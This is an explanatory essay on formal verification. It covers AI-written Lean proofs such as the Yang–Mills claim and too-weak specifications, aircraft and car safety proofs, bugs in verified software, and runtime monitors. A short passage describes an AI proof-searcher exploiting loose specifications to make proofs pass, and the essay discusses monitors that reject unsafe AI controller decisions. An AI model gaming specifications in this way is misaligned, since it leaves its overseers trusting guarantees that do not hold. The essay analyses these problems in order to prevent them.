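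By comparison, the free field is easy, and mathematicians have understood it for decades. In March 2026, Douglas and colleagues published a construction of it in Lean to test whether formalizing such theories had become practical. They first assumed three standard results without proof. In later versions, they proved or avoided these results, so the construction now depends only on Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib.

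The formalization defines a quantum field theory using a variant of the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms by James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe, in which a field theory is a probability distribution over all possible configurations of the field. One reason for this choice was that Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, covers probability fairly well but had too little on the operators that Wightman's axioms need. The Lean axioms also differ in detail from those in Glimm and Jaffe's book. One of them, which ensures that there is only one vacuum, covers a smaller class of functions and uses a different notion of convergence. The paper argues in ordinary mathematical prose that the Lean version implies the original.

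In *Formalization of QFT?* (2026), Peter Woit of Columbia University objected to the definition itself. He pointed out that physicists have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory to formalize. He called the probability version a straitjacket that fits scalar fields but not the gauge fields and matter particles of the real world. He thought Osterwalder and Schrader's own axioms would have been more natural, but that showing the free field satisfies them would be too easy to make a project. The formalizers answered that pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter, also takes the form of a probability distribution.

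In a comment on Woit's post, the physicist Erhard Seiler agreed that physics gives no reason to demand a probability distribution, and noted that the demand excludes some theories with a nonzero density of matter. He raised the more serious difficulty that neither Wightman's axioms nor Osterwalder and Schrader's fully suit Yang–Mills theory, because its basic fields depend partly on arbitrary choices of description. The axioms may work for quantities that do not depend on those choices, such as energy density, but it is unclear whether these quantities capture everything physicists mean by the theory. Seiler had tried to write more suitable axioms in a 1982 monograph. He says they looked "somewhat ugly", and nobody proved that they lead back to a quantum theory.

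The Glimm–Jaffe axioms are also easy to satisfy. A field that is certain to be zero everywhere meets all of them, but its only state is the vacuum and nothing ever happens. This is the counterpart of the hovering brick in particle mechanics. A theorem that some four-dimensional field theory satisfies the axioms is therefore nearly worthless by itself, which is why the prize problem requires the theory to be "nontrivial".

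### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. The proof starts from a grid, an approach Woit had thought exhausted, and comes with a formal version in Lean. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists and mathematical physicists and let them decide when to publish it. The chair was David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for showing that the force between quarks weakens at short distances. The other members included Arthur Jaffe, whose axioms the free-field project had used, and Michael Douglas, who had led that project.

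4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physicist's blog, explains why such a problem seemed an unlikely target for AI. The field had so many competing assumptions, and objections to them, that solving the problem would require persuading people that a particular approach counted as a solution, and computing power does not obviously help with that.

The committee's work supports this. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones. They published a favourable assessment a week later. In a further statement under the same title, on 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the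 theorem proved is the one announced". They had found that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

So the mistake was in the formal description of what the construction was supposed to achieve, not in the construction itself. Lean could not have detected this, because the weaker theorem was true and its proof was valid. Finding the mistake required people who knew what Yang–Mills theory should look like and suspected that something else might satisfy the same description.

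*Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (Antipov, 2026) lists what the proof leaves open. The mass gap is still unproved, so nobody has won the million dollars. The proof also does not show that the theory is unique when the volume of space becomes infinite, so different ways of enlarging the volume might lead to different theories.

OpenAI's announcement covered much more than pure Yang–Mills theory. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, the Santa Barbara institute where Gross works, describes a result about quantum chromodynamics (the full theory of quarks and gluons) and "completions of the Standard Model", with Yang–Mills existence as a subproblem. The committee held the proofs back while it checked them, and many researchers objected to the secrecy. It released the remaining material on 25 November, marked as unassessed.

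Criticism of the new material began the same day. OpenAI had described one result as a unified completion of the Standard Model. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quoted a critic who called this description "simply fraudulent" because the construction has no Higgs field, which gives many of the model's particles their mass. The description may be careless rather than fraudulent. But if the critic is right about the Higgs field, the theorem can be correct and still not be about the Standard Model.

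### Four questions about a Lean proof

Buzzard wrote his post two days after the committee's assessment, for readers who wanted to know what "checked in Lean" is worth when an AI system has written the code. He proposes four questions, only one of which needs human judgement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* briefly restates them.

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | A person who knows both Lean and the subject |
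| Does the code compile? | A large enough computer |
| Does the proof use only the stated axioms? | A command in Lean |
| Does a second kernel agree? | Another program |

Compiling a proof can be a problem in practice. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until the company lent him a computer with 96 processor cores. Checking which axioms a proof uses reveals whether it assumes what it should establish and whether it contains gaps marked "sorry". Checking it with a second kernel guards against faults in Lean itself, such as the kernel bug its developers described in August 2026.

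Checking that the formal statement is the intended one can take the longest. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay prize problems, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups in October, and about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are correct.

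The existence of a proof is good evidence against errors that make a formal statement too strong, but not against errors that make it too weak. The classification theorem for finite simple groups gives a list and states that every finite simple group is on it. If a definition dropped a group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But if a definition were so broad that the list included more than it should, the theorem would only become easier to prove. The errors in the Yang–Mills theorem and in Karazoupis's version of Goldbach both made the statement too weak.

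A formal statement can also correctly express a result other than the paper's main one. Of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, 290 came with Lean code, and Buzzard counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has no reason to expect the other papers to fail his tests, but many of the tests had not been run when he wrote.

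Artificial Wasteland, a small website, applied the four questions to itself and its 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled in the newest release of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. If this is at all typical, the mechanical checks are now the reliable part, and mistakes are more likely in the sentences that readers see.

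### Libraries of physics

Physicists can reduce this risk by reusing carefully reviewed definitions. Mathlib works this way. Its reviewers insist on readable code, which slows additions but gives users some reason to trust definitions they have not read. PhysLean is a newer library for physics, and Douglas and colleagues warn that large gaps remain in the mathematics it needs. They also found that long algebraic calculations, which are common in physics, are surprisingly awkward in Lean.

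Formalization can expose errors in published physics too. In March 2026 Joseph Tooby-Smith, who started PhysLean, reported an error he had found while formalizing a widely cited 2006 paper about a model with two Higgs fields. The error, which readers had missed for twenty years, invalidated the paper's main theorem on when the model is stable.

In more specialized libraries, much depends on the qualifications attached to a result. *lgt*, a Lean library for Yang–Mills theory on a grid, has contained a complete proof of a mass gap since May 2026. The proof covers strong coupling, where the force is powerful at the scale of the grid. The prize problem concerns continuous space, and reaching it requires weakening the coupling as the grid spacing shrinks, so the theorem does not cover that case. The restriction is clear in the library's documentation, but someone who saw only the theorem's name,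 which contains the words "mass gap", could easily misread the result.

Names are more misleading when nobody has reviewed their definitions. *New Member* (Washburn, 2025), a post on the Lean community's forum, offers 9,250 lines of code as a proof of Yang–Mills existence and the mass gap, with no added axioms and no "sorry". The theorem says that an object with the property `is_pure_su3_ym` exists. A reader takes this to mean pure Yang–Mills theory, but Lean treats the name only as a label, as Hilbert's geometry did "point" and "line". Lean would also accept the theorem if somebody defined the property so that every field had it. Washburn's proof relied on his own framework, Recognition Science, and sixteen months later Gross's committee still counted the mass gap as open.

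### When proofs become cheap

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have been sceptical of formal verification since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls OpenAI's 722 papers industrial pollution and counts specification among three fatal weaknesses of automated proof. The Yang–Mills case supports them on specification but fits the rest of their argument less well. The committee confirmed the theorem fifteen days after OpenAI announced it, although Antipov reports that the members did not yet fully understand the proof and used an OpenAI model to help them study the code. They needed to understand the theorem, but could rely on Lean to check most of the proof.

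*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this division of labour can go wrong. A faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which the paper proves is in general harder than the halting problem. A specialist can still check one page of definitions. The paper also argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. If so, the written argument remains unchecked, but the theorem is still proved as long as the Lean statement is the intended one.

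Engineers who verify software have reached a similar view. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Their company sells this kind of work, so they have an interest in saying this, but the physicists' experience also supports their claim.

For AI guarantees, the statement to worry about is the safety specification. The water tank in the earlier example has to stay below 90 °C. If an engineer writes this requirement as "the margin 90 − T is never negative" and stores the temperature T as a natural number, Lean evaluates 90 − 95 as 0. The requirement therefore holds even when the water is at 95 °C, and a verifier can prove it for any controller. A reviewer can catch the mistake by testing the requirement at 95 °C and seeing that it passes.

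That test works because everyone agrees that 95 is too hot. The committee could write stronger tests because physicists have worked with Yang–Mills theory for seventy years and have rival axiom systems, simulations and measurements to compare a new definition with. Nobody has an established theory of what it means for an AI system to leave people unharmed. Reviewers can still collect clear cases of harm and of harmless behaviour, and check that the specification sorts them correctly. They will find gross errors this way, as with the tank, but they have no accepted reference for disputed cases, so they could miss a definition that is slightly too weak.

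A specification that is too strict will annoy engineers, who have to find out why safe designs can't be proved safe. One that is too loose makes every proof easier, so nobody has a practical reason to re-read it. An AI system that searches for the shortest proof will tend to find and use loose definitions, without any intention to deceive. It would be sensible to have people look for these definitions before the search begins, and not to let the system that writes the proofs also write the specification.

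## Proofs about aircraft, cars and software

Aviation engineers define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each aircraft must therefore stay out of a flat disc around the other, shaped like a hockey puck. Because engineers have specified precisely what the aircraft must avoid, a proof that they avoid it depends mainly on how pilots and aircraft behave.

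### Safe regions for aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration decided in the 1970s to develop an on-board collision-avoidance system, after a series of mid-air collisions. The result, TCAS, has prevented many accidents, and the agency designed ACAS X as its successor. ACAS X gives only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It chooses the advice by looking up scores in a large table. A near collision lowers a score a lot, and interrupting the pilot lowers it a little.

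The table divides the possible encounters into 29 million regions, too many to verify directly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore worked independently of it. Using Platzer's differential dynamic logic, they proved from which positions and speeds a given piece of advice prevents every near collision. Then they checked whether the table gives that advice only where it is safe. Their model assumes the following:

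- The other aircraft, called the intruder, keeps a constant speed and direction.
- The pilot starts to comply within a fixed delay, typically 5 seconds for a first advisory.
- She then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g or more until she reaches the advised rate.
- During the delay she may do anything, provided that her vertical acceleration stays below a limit, usually half of g.

These assumptions allow infinitely many flight paths, but checking an advisory to climb requires examining only the lowest one. If the intruder passes below the disc all along that path, it also does so on every higher path.

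Suppose a pilot in level flight is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Another aircraft is approaching head-on at the same altitude, and the distance between the two shrinks by 800 feet per second. How far away must the other aircraft be for the advice to be safe?

| What the pilot may do first | Time until she is certainly 100 feet higher | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, she complies at once | 5.6 seconds | 4,900 feet |
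| Fly level for 5 seconds | 10.6 seconds | 8,900 feet |
| Accelerate downwards at half of g for 5 seconds | 45 seconds | 36,000 feet |

The theorem in the last row covers far more pilots than the one in the first, but it certifies the advice only when the intruder is almost seven miles away. Jeannin and colleagues admit that such a pilot may be unrealistic.

### Billions of counterexamples

The table stores scores for 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advice. A cluster of ten computers checked them in about eight days. A combination counted as a counterexample if the table's advice did not meet the proven condition but some other advice would have.

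The first check required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. It found about 15 billion counterexamples among 196 billion combinations. The designers of ACAS X considered many of these false alarms, because the system often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if needed. Jeannin and colleagues then proved the safety of a second set of regions, in which an advisory is acceptable as long as a later one can still correct it.

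| Condition | Combinations checked | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe if followed for ever | 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion |
| Safe or still correctable | 648 billion | 32 to 899 million |

The ranges reflect different assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration. In another 10 to 14 billion combinations, no available advice passed. Some of these combinations may be harmless, since the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

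In one counterexample to the first condition, the pilot is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet away, 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If nobody intervenes, she passes about 560 feet above it. The table advises her not to climb. If she obeys at once and receives no further advice, the two aircraft pass about 30 feet apart vertically. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour through simulations and was correcting it in a later version.

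The proof was therefore most useful for finding mistakes. It did not show that ACAS X is safe, because the comparison assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and tested only the stored combinations, although in flight the system also interpolates between them. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes another assumption by letting the intruder's pilot make independent decisions, including ones that make the situation worse. Even transferring a proof between two versions of one model takes work. Jeannin and colleagues used one formula for the proof and another for checking the table, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) notes that they had to transfer the safety result by hand.

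The assumption that pilots comply failed over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend. They followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. A theorem about the TCAS advice alone would still have been correct, but it would not have applied because one crew did not follow the advice.

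### A safe distance between cars

Car makers cannot prove that a car on the road will never be in a collision. A car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy motorway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, observe that the only way to avoid this risk is to stay in the parking lot. They propose a more modest specification, that a self-driving car never *causes* an accident.

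Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. It starts from five rules of common sense, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind. For two cars in one lane, the rule requires a minimum distance of

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the rear car may accelerate during it. Afterwards the rear car brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at c at most. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

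Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response takes 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b is 5 and c is 8. Then

d = 30 + 1 + 102.4 − 56.25 ≈ 77 metres

The result depends heavily on the brakes.

| Rear car brakes at (at least) | Front car brakes at (at most) | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 77 m |
| 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 88 m |
| 5 m/s² | stops instantly | 133 m |
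| 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 145 m |

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is short. The situation is dangerous when the distance is less than d. When it becomes dangerous, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes and keep braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The distance was safe just before, so this response avoids a collision by the definition of d. The same argument applies each time the situation becomes dangerous. With several cars nearby, the car works out the response to each one separately and follows the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes the rule for cars travelling in the same lane and proves that they do not collide, using KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Jeannin and colleagues also used.

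Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't rule out an accident if the front car brakes harder than c. The car behind cannot know how good the front car's brakes are. Setting c very high would make the assumption safer, but cars would drive too cautiously to be useful. In the extreme case, every car would have to treat the one in front as if it were standing still. The researchers want regulators to choose the values, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others.

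### Ice, slopes and sensors

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), by the safety engineer Philip Koopman and his co-authors, examines what happens when a real car uses these equations. It points out that the equations need correct measurements as well as correct physics. Braking depends on the road as much as on the car. A deceleration of 8 m/s² is normal on dry asphalt, but a snowy road may allow only 3 m/s². A 10% downhill slope reduces both cars' deceleration by about 1 m/s² and lengthens the safe distance in the example from 77 to 94 metres.

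Choosing values that are safe on any road would reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car always stayed 145 metres behind the one ahead, a lane at this speed could carry about 720 cars an hour instead of 1,300, and bad enough conditions would require an even longer distance. Koopman and his co-authors conclude that variation and uncertainty make it hard to guarantee safety while letting the car drive normally.

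They therefore suggest dividing the conditions into many small sets, each with its own values. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the set that covers the road it is on. This makes the problem much clearer, but it requires knowing the probability that the car has picked correctly, which no theorem about braking provides.

The original paper gives a partial answer by allowing different values for wet roads, ice and snow. That works if the car recognizes the surface in time, but it does not help with a patch of ice in the shade of a bridge on an otherwise dry road. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) lists later projects that allow for perception errors or fit the values to recordings of ordinary driving. These projects can make the assumptions more realistic, but somebody still has to decide how unlikely an ice patch must be before a car may ignore it.

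### Counting crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, instead supports its claims by comparing how often its cars are involved in crashes with how often human drivers are.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had called it naive to try to establish a self-driving car's safety by counting the miles it drives. They estimated that human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, so showing that a machine is equally safe would take over a million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. They thought society would demand a machine a thousand times safer, which would take 30 billion miles. Any change to the software might introduce a new fault, so the count would have to start again.

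Their figures are, if anything, too low. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 37% chance of completing a million hours without a fatal accident. Ruling out that level of danger with 95% confidence requires about three million hours without a fatal accident.

The objection is strong for deaths but much weaker for crashes that injure someone, which are what Waymo mostly measures. These are far more common than fatal crashes, so the company needs far fewer miles for a meaningful comparison. A crash count also includes the effects of ice, slopes, worn tyres and faulty sensors, even if nobody has thought to list them. But it combines many versions of the software and is little evidence about places or weather in which the cars have not driven. Counting failures also requires surviving them, so it cannot establish the safety of a system whose first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

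Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also found a flaw in using simulation to collect billions of miles without risk. A simulator might predict the accident rate of one driving program almost perfectly and still be wrong about a new one. The new program might occasionally make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. If the old program never did this, the simulator could be wrong about how people react, and comparing its predictions with the old program's accident rate would not have revealed the error. Jackson's warning about domain assumptions applies to simulators too.

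### Bugs in verified software

Even software with a machine-checked proof can have bugs, though software ought to be easier to reason about than traffic, because people have designed everything a program interacts with, down to the processor. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs across three systems with such proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which store data on several servers so that the service survives if one server crashes.

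| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors, and they specifically checked the protocols, the rules by which servers agree on the data. Protocols are notoriously hard to program, and mature systems without proofs have many errors in them. Verification evidently worked where the developers applied it.

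Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the software's surroundings. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at the wrong moment destroyed both. In another case, a server more than 500,000 requests behind could crash the leading server while catching up. The function responsible came from verified code, but the proof did not cover how much memory it would use.

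The errors in specifications resemble the ones mathematicians have found in Lean. IronFleet carried out each request exactly once, as intended, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the feature, and the altered program still passed verification. They turned this into a general test, which involves breaking a program on purpose and checking whether it fails verification.

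These were research prototypes, and three systems are a small sample. But Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes the same pattern in cryptographic software over a decade. The company's engineers repeatedly found bugs in the unverified code around their libraries, while large verified parts had none. The support software can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program, by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. This exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the code that Lean programs need to run.

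### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, such proofs were impractical for most developers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported on a project with the company Theorem in which the AI system Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The project began with existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds inputs to one part of a library and watches for a crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program converted the tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 33 lines per machine instruction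 for a typical program. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The proofs concern the compiled program, which contains the instructions the processor carries out, so a faulty compiler cannot invalidate them the way it could invalidate a proof about source code. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the guarantees cover only those 239 entry points and hold in a model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor that few desktop computers use. Most desktops have x86 processors, which need different machine code and are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof covering the whole run of one x86 program under Linux, which the companies involved believe to be the first of its kind.

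The property is also limited. A program satisfies it by finishing without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, so a library that unpacked every photograph as the same image could satisfy it. Claude proved a stronger property for the version of zlib in the Linux kernel, that the program follows the published standard for the format.

Starting from fuzz tests was a clever way to obtain specifications, because programmers had already written the tests and nobody disputes that a crash is bad. Tolmach and Klaus note that formal models can also help with testing, because a model can serve as a reference for testing later versions of a program even before anyone has proved anything about it.

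### Memory cells that leak

Proofs about programs normally assume that memory keeps a stored value until the program overwrites it. Memory chips do not always do this. Each memory cell holds its bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away, so the chip has to restore it many times a second. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of cells makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. Some bits then flip before the chip restores their charge, even though no program has written to those cells. The effect, known as Rowhammer, appeared in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

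A year later, researchers at Google used it to take control of a computer from a program with no special privileges. Even a flawless proof that the operating system never grants such control would not prevent this, because the attack changes memory without going through the operating system. Manufacturers added defences, but in 2020 another group found patterns of memory reads that bypassed them on some chips.

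The assumption about memory thus has a domain of validity, as Hooke's law does. Ordinary programs almost never leave it, since they don't need to read the same rows hundreds of thousands of times in a fraction of a second, but an attacker may do so deliberately. The usual evidence that memory is reliable comes from ordinary use, so it is weak evidence about a program that someone has written, or an AI system has found, because it makes the memory fail.

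### Checking the model while the machine runs

In 2014 Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex, a method for checking during operation whether a machine's behaviour still fits the model used in its safety proof. A safety theorem [α]P applies as long as the latest sensor readings could have come from a run of the model α. Otherwise the proof no longer guarantees safety, and the machine should switch to a fallback, such as braking.

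ModelPlex works the condition out in advance and reduces it to simple arithmetic, with a proof that the arithmetic is correct. For a braking car in the RSS example, it includes

v₂ ≤ v₁ − 5τ

where v₁ and v₂ are two successive speeds and τ is the time between them, as long as the car has not yet stopped. If the car measures its speed every tenth of a second, the speed must fall by at least 0.5 m/s each time. *Slow Down, Move Over* uses monitors derived from its formal model in a similar way, to measure how well a driving simulation agrees with that model.

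A second monitor checks each decision of the controller before the machine acts on it. This suits AI because the controller can be a neural network that nobody has verified. If the network proposes to accelerate when the proof allows only braking, the monitor rejects the proposal. A third monitor checks whether a decision would remain safe if the machine deviated from the model by up to a certain amount, which somebody has to specify.

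The monitor can detect a departure from the model only after it has happened. Suppose the rear car keeps a distance of 77 metres because its model assumes it can brake at 5 m/s² or more, but the road under it is icy and allows only 3. The front car, still on dry asphalt, brakes at 8. After its response time of one second, the rear car brakes as hard as it can, and a tenth of a second later its speed has fallen by 0.3 m/s instead of 0.5. The monitor raises the alarm almost immediately. But the fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing, and about four seconds later it hits the front car at 20 metres per second, or 73 km/h.

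To prevent this, the car would have had to detect the ice while it could still drop back to 145 metres. Gentle braking would not have revealed the ice, because both surfaces allow a deceleration of 1 m/s². Sensor errors delay detection further. If each speed reading can be off by 0.1 m/s, a true drop of 0.3 m/s can look like 0.5 m/s, so the monitor needs several readings to tell the surfaces apart.

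Some mismatches between the model and the physical system never show up in the readings. When limescale made the sensor in the water tank read 6 °C low, the temperature still appeared to rise and level off as the model predicted, so a monitor that relied on that sensor would have found nothing wrong. A monitor can detect relay contacts that weld shut, because the reading keeps climbing after the controller has ordered the current off. At full power, a household heater warms its tank by a degree every few minutes, which leaves time to trip a second relay if one is installed.

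## World models proposed for AI guarantees

Engineers wrote each of the water heater, aircraft and car models for one machine and one task. A guarantee for a general-purpose AI system needs a model of everything the system might affect. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of getting such a model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

### From black box to physical law

| Level | World model | Nearest example |
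|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so that assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data | An ordinary chatbot |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that learns which states of matter can turn into which |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already have | Experimental systems only |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, which human experts have fully audited | Hooke's law with a measured yield limit |
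| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | None, though the derivation of fluid equations from hard spheres comes closest |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | A proof that a formula never outputs a negative number |

A causal model describes what would change if someone intervened, for instance by closing a valve. The examples in the last column are not from Dalrymple and colleagues, who are more optimistic about the upper levels. They expect models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft and self-driving cars, to reach level 4 or 5.

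Judging by the record of physics, those models belong on level 3. Nobody has derived the stiffness of steel or the grip of a tyre from fundamental laws in a form that a proof checker could accept. Engineers measure these quantities, and other engineers review the results. Even the theorems about gases assume idealized spheres and give no error bound for a real container of gas.

For level 4, Dalrymple and colleagues rely on Carroll's claim that the known laws of physics are complete for everyday conditions. Their specification would also forbid the AI system from ever pushing anything outside those conditions. They admit that producing and verifying such models would take an immense amount of computation.

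The second law's limit on extractable work does not fit on any one level, because it requires no model of the machine but does require measurements of the fuel's energy and entropy. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for mixing levels, and suggest strong models for the engineered parts of a system and weaker ones for its interactions with people.

### What makes an abstraction sound

Suppose a coarse model of the water tank records the temperature only in whole degrees, rounded down, and the heater warms the water by 0.3 °C a minute. Water at 60.4 °C reaches 60.7 °C after a minute, so the coarse state is still 60. Water at 60.8 °C reaches 61.1 °C, and the coarse state becomes 61. A sound model must therefore allow both 60 and 61 to follow 60.

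In general, let F(x) be the set of detailed states that can follow the state x, let a(x) be the coarse description of x, and let G(k) be the set of coarse states that the model allows after k. The abstraction is sound if

a(x′) ∈ G(a(x)) for every x and every x′ in F(x)

Dalrymple and colleagues use a version of this condition for systems that involve chance. The condition ensures that the coarse model includes everything that can really happen, but it doesn't make the model precise. After ten minutes, the real water has warmed by 3 degrees and its coarse state is 63. The model allows every value from 60 to 70, because each minute it lets the temperature rise by one degree or stay the same. A verifier using this model would never accept an unsafe heating plan, but it might reject many safe ones.

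### A set that contains the truth

A coarse model can support a guarantee without predicting exactly what will happen. It can return a set of possible outcomes, and the verifier checks that every outcome in the set is safe. The guarantee holds as long as the real outcome is in the set.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) defines a safeguard that accepts an observation only if every world in a given set that could have produced that observation passes the safety test. For the safeguard to be sound, the set must include every world that can actually occur, but it may include others too.

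The original tank controller assumed a sensor error of at most 2 °C and cut the current at a reading of 85 °C, so the water peaked at 89 °C or less. If the error can be as large as *e*, the cut-off must drop to 87 − *e* to give the same peak. But the sensor might also read too high, so the current could be cut when the water is cooler than the reading. The tank is useful only if the water gets hot enough, and British guidance is to store hot water at 60 °C or more to control Legionella bacteria.

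| Assumed sensor error, up to | Cut-off reading | True temperature at cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 85 °C | 83 to 87 °C |
| 6 °C | 81 °C | 75 to 87 °C |
| 13 °C | 74 °C | 61 to 87 °C |
| 20 °C | 67 °C | 47 to 87 °C |
| 40 °C | 47 °C | 7 to 87 °C |

The limescale that made the original design fail caused the sensor to read 6 °C low. With the set in the second row, the controller would have cut the current when the water was at 87 °C, and the guarantee would have held. The set in the third row also covers much worse faults, and the water still gets hot enough. With the set in the fourth row, the controller is safe but is no longer guaranteed to produce clean water. With the set in the last row, the sensor might read 50 °C in water at 10 °C, and the heater would never switch on. If the sensor may show any reading, the only controller with a guarantee is one that never heats the water.

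More information can shrink the set again. If one sensor puts the water temperature between 68 and 94 °C and a second puts it between 73 and 77 °C, the true value lies in the overlap, provided both error limits are right. If the two ranges do not overlap, at least one of the limits must be wrong, and the controller should shut the heater down.

Someone still has to decide how wide the set should be. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could learn a range of theories from data and weight each by how well it fits, a method called Bayesian induction. The exact calculation usually takes far too long, but approximations improve with more computing power. However, a theory that was never a candidate gets no weight, no matter how long the computer runs. If every candidate theory of the tank assumes a clean sensor, more computation cannot correct that assumption.

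### When the probabilities are unknown

Sometimes the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, start with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are green or blue in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, but the chance of drawing green could be anything from 0 to 2/3. They describe the urn by a credal set, which is the set of all probability distributions that fit these facts.

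In another example, a robot has to make two moves, each with a 60% to 90% chance of success. The chance that both succeed is between 36% and 81%. This range justifies a guarantee of at least 36%, but not the 56% obtained by assuming the midpoint of 75% for each move. For ten moves, the range is 0.6% to 35%, so the robot would probably fail even in the best case.

It also matters whether one unknown can depend on another event. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin to choose between two doors, one of which is locked. If which door is locked doesn't depend on the coin, the robot chooses the locked door with probability exactly one half, even if nobody knows which door is more likely to be locked. If an intruder sees how the coin lands before locking a door, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

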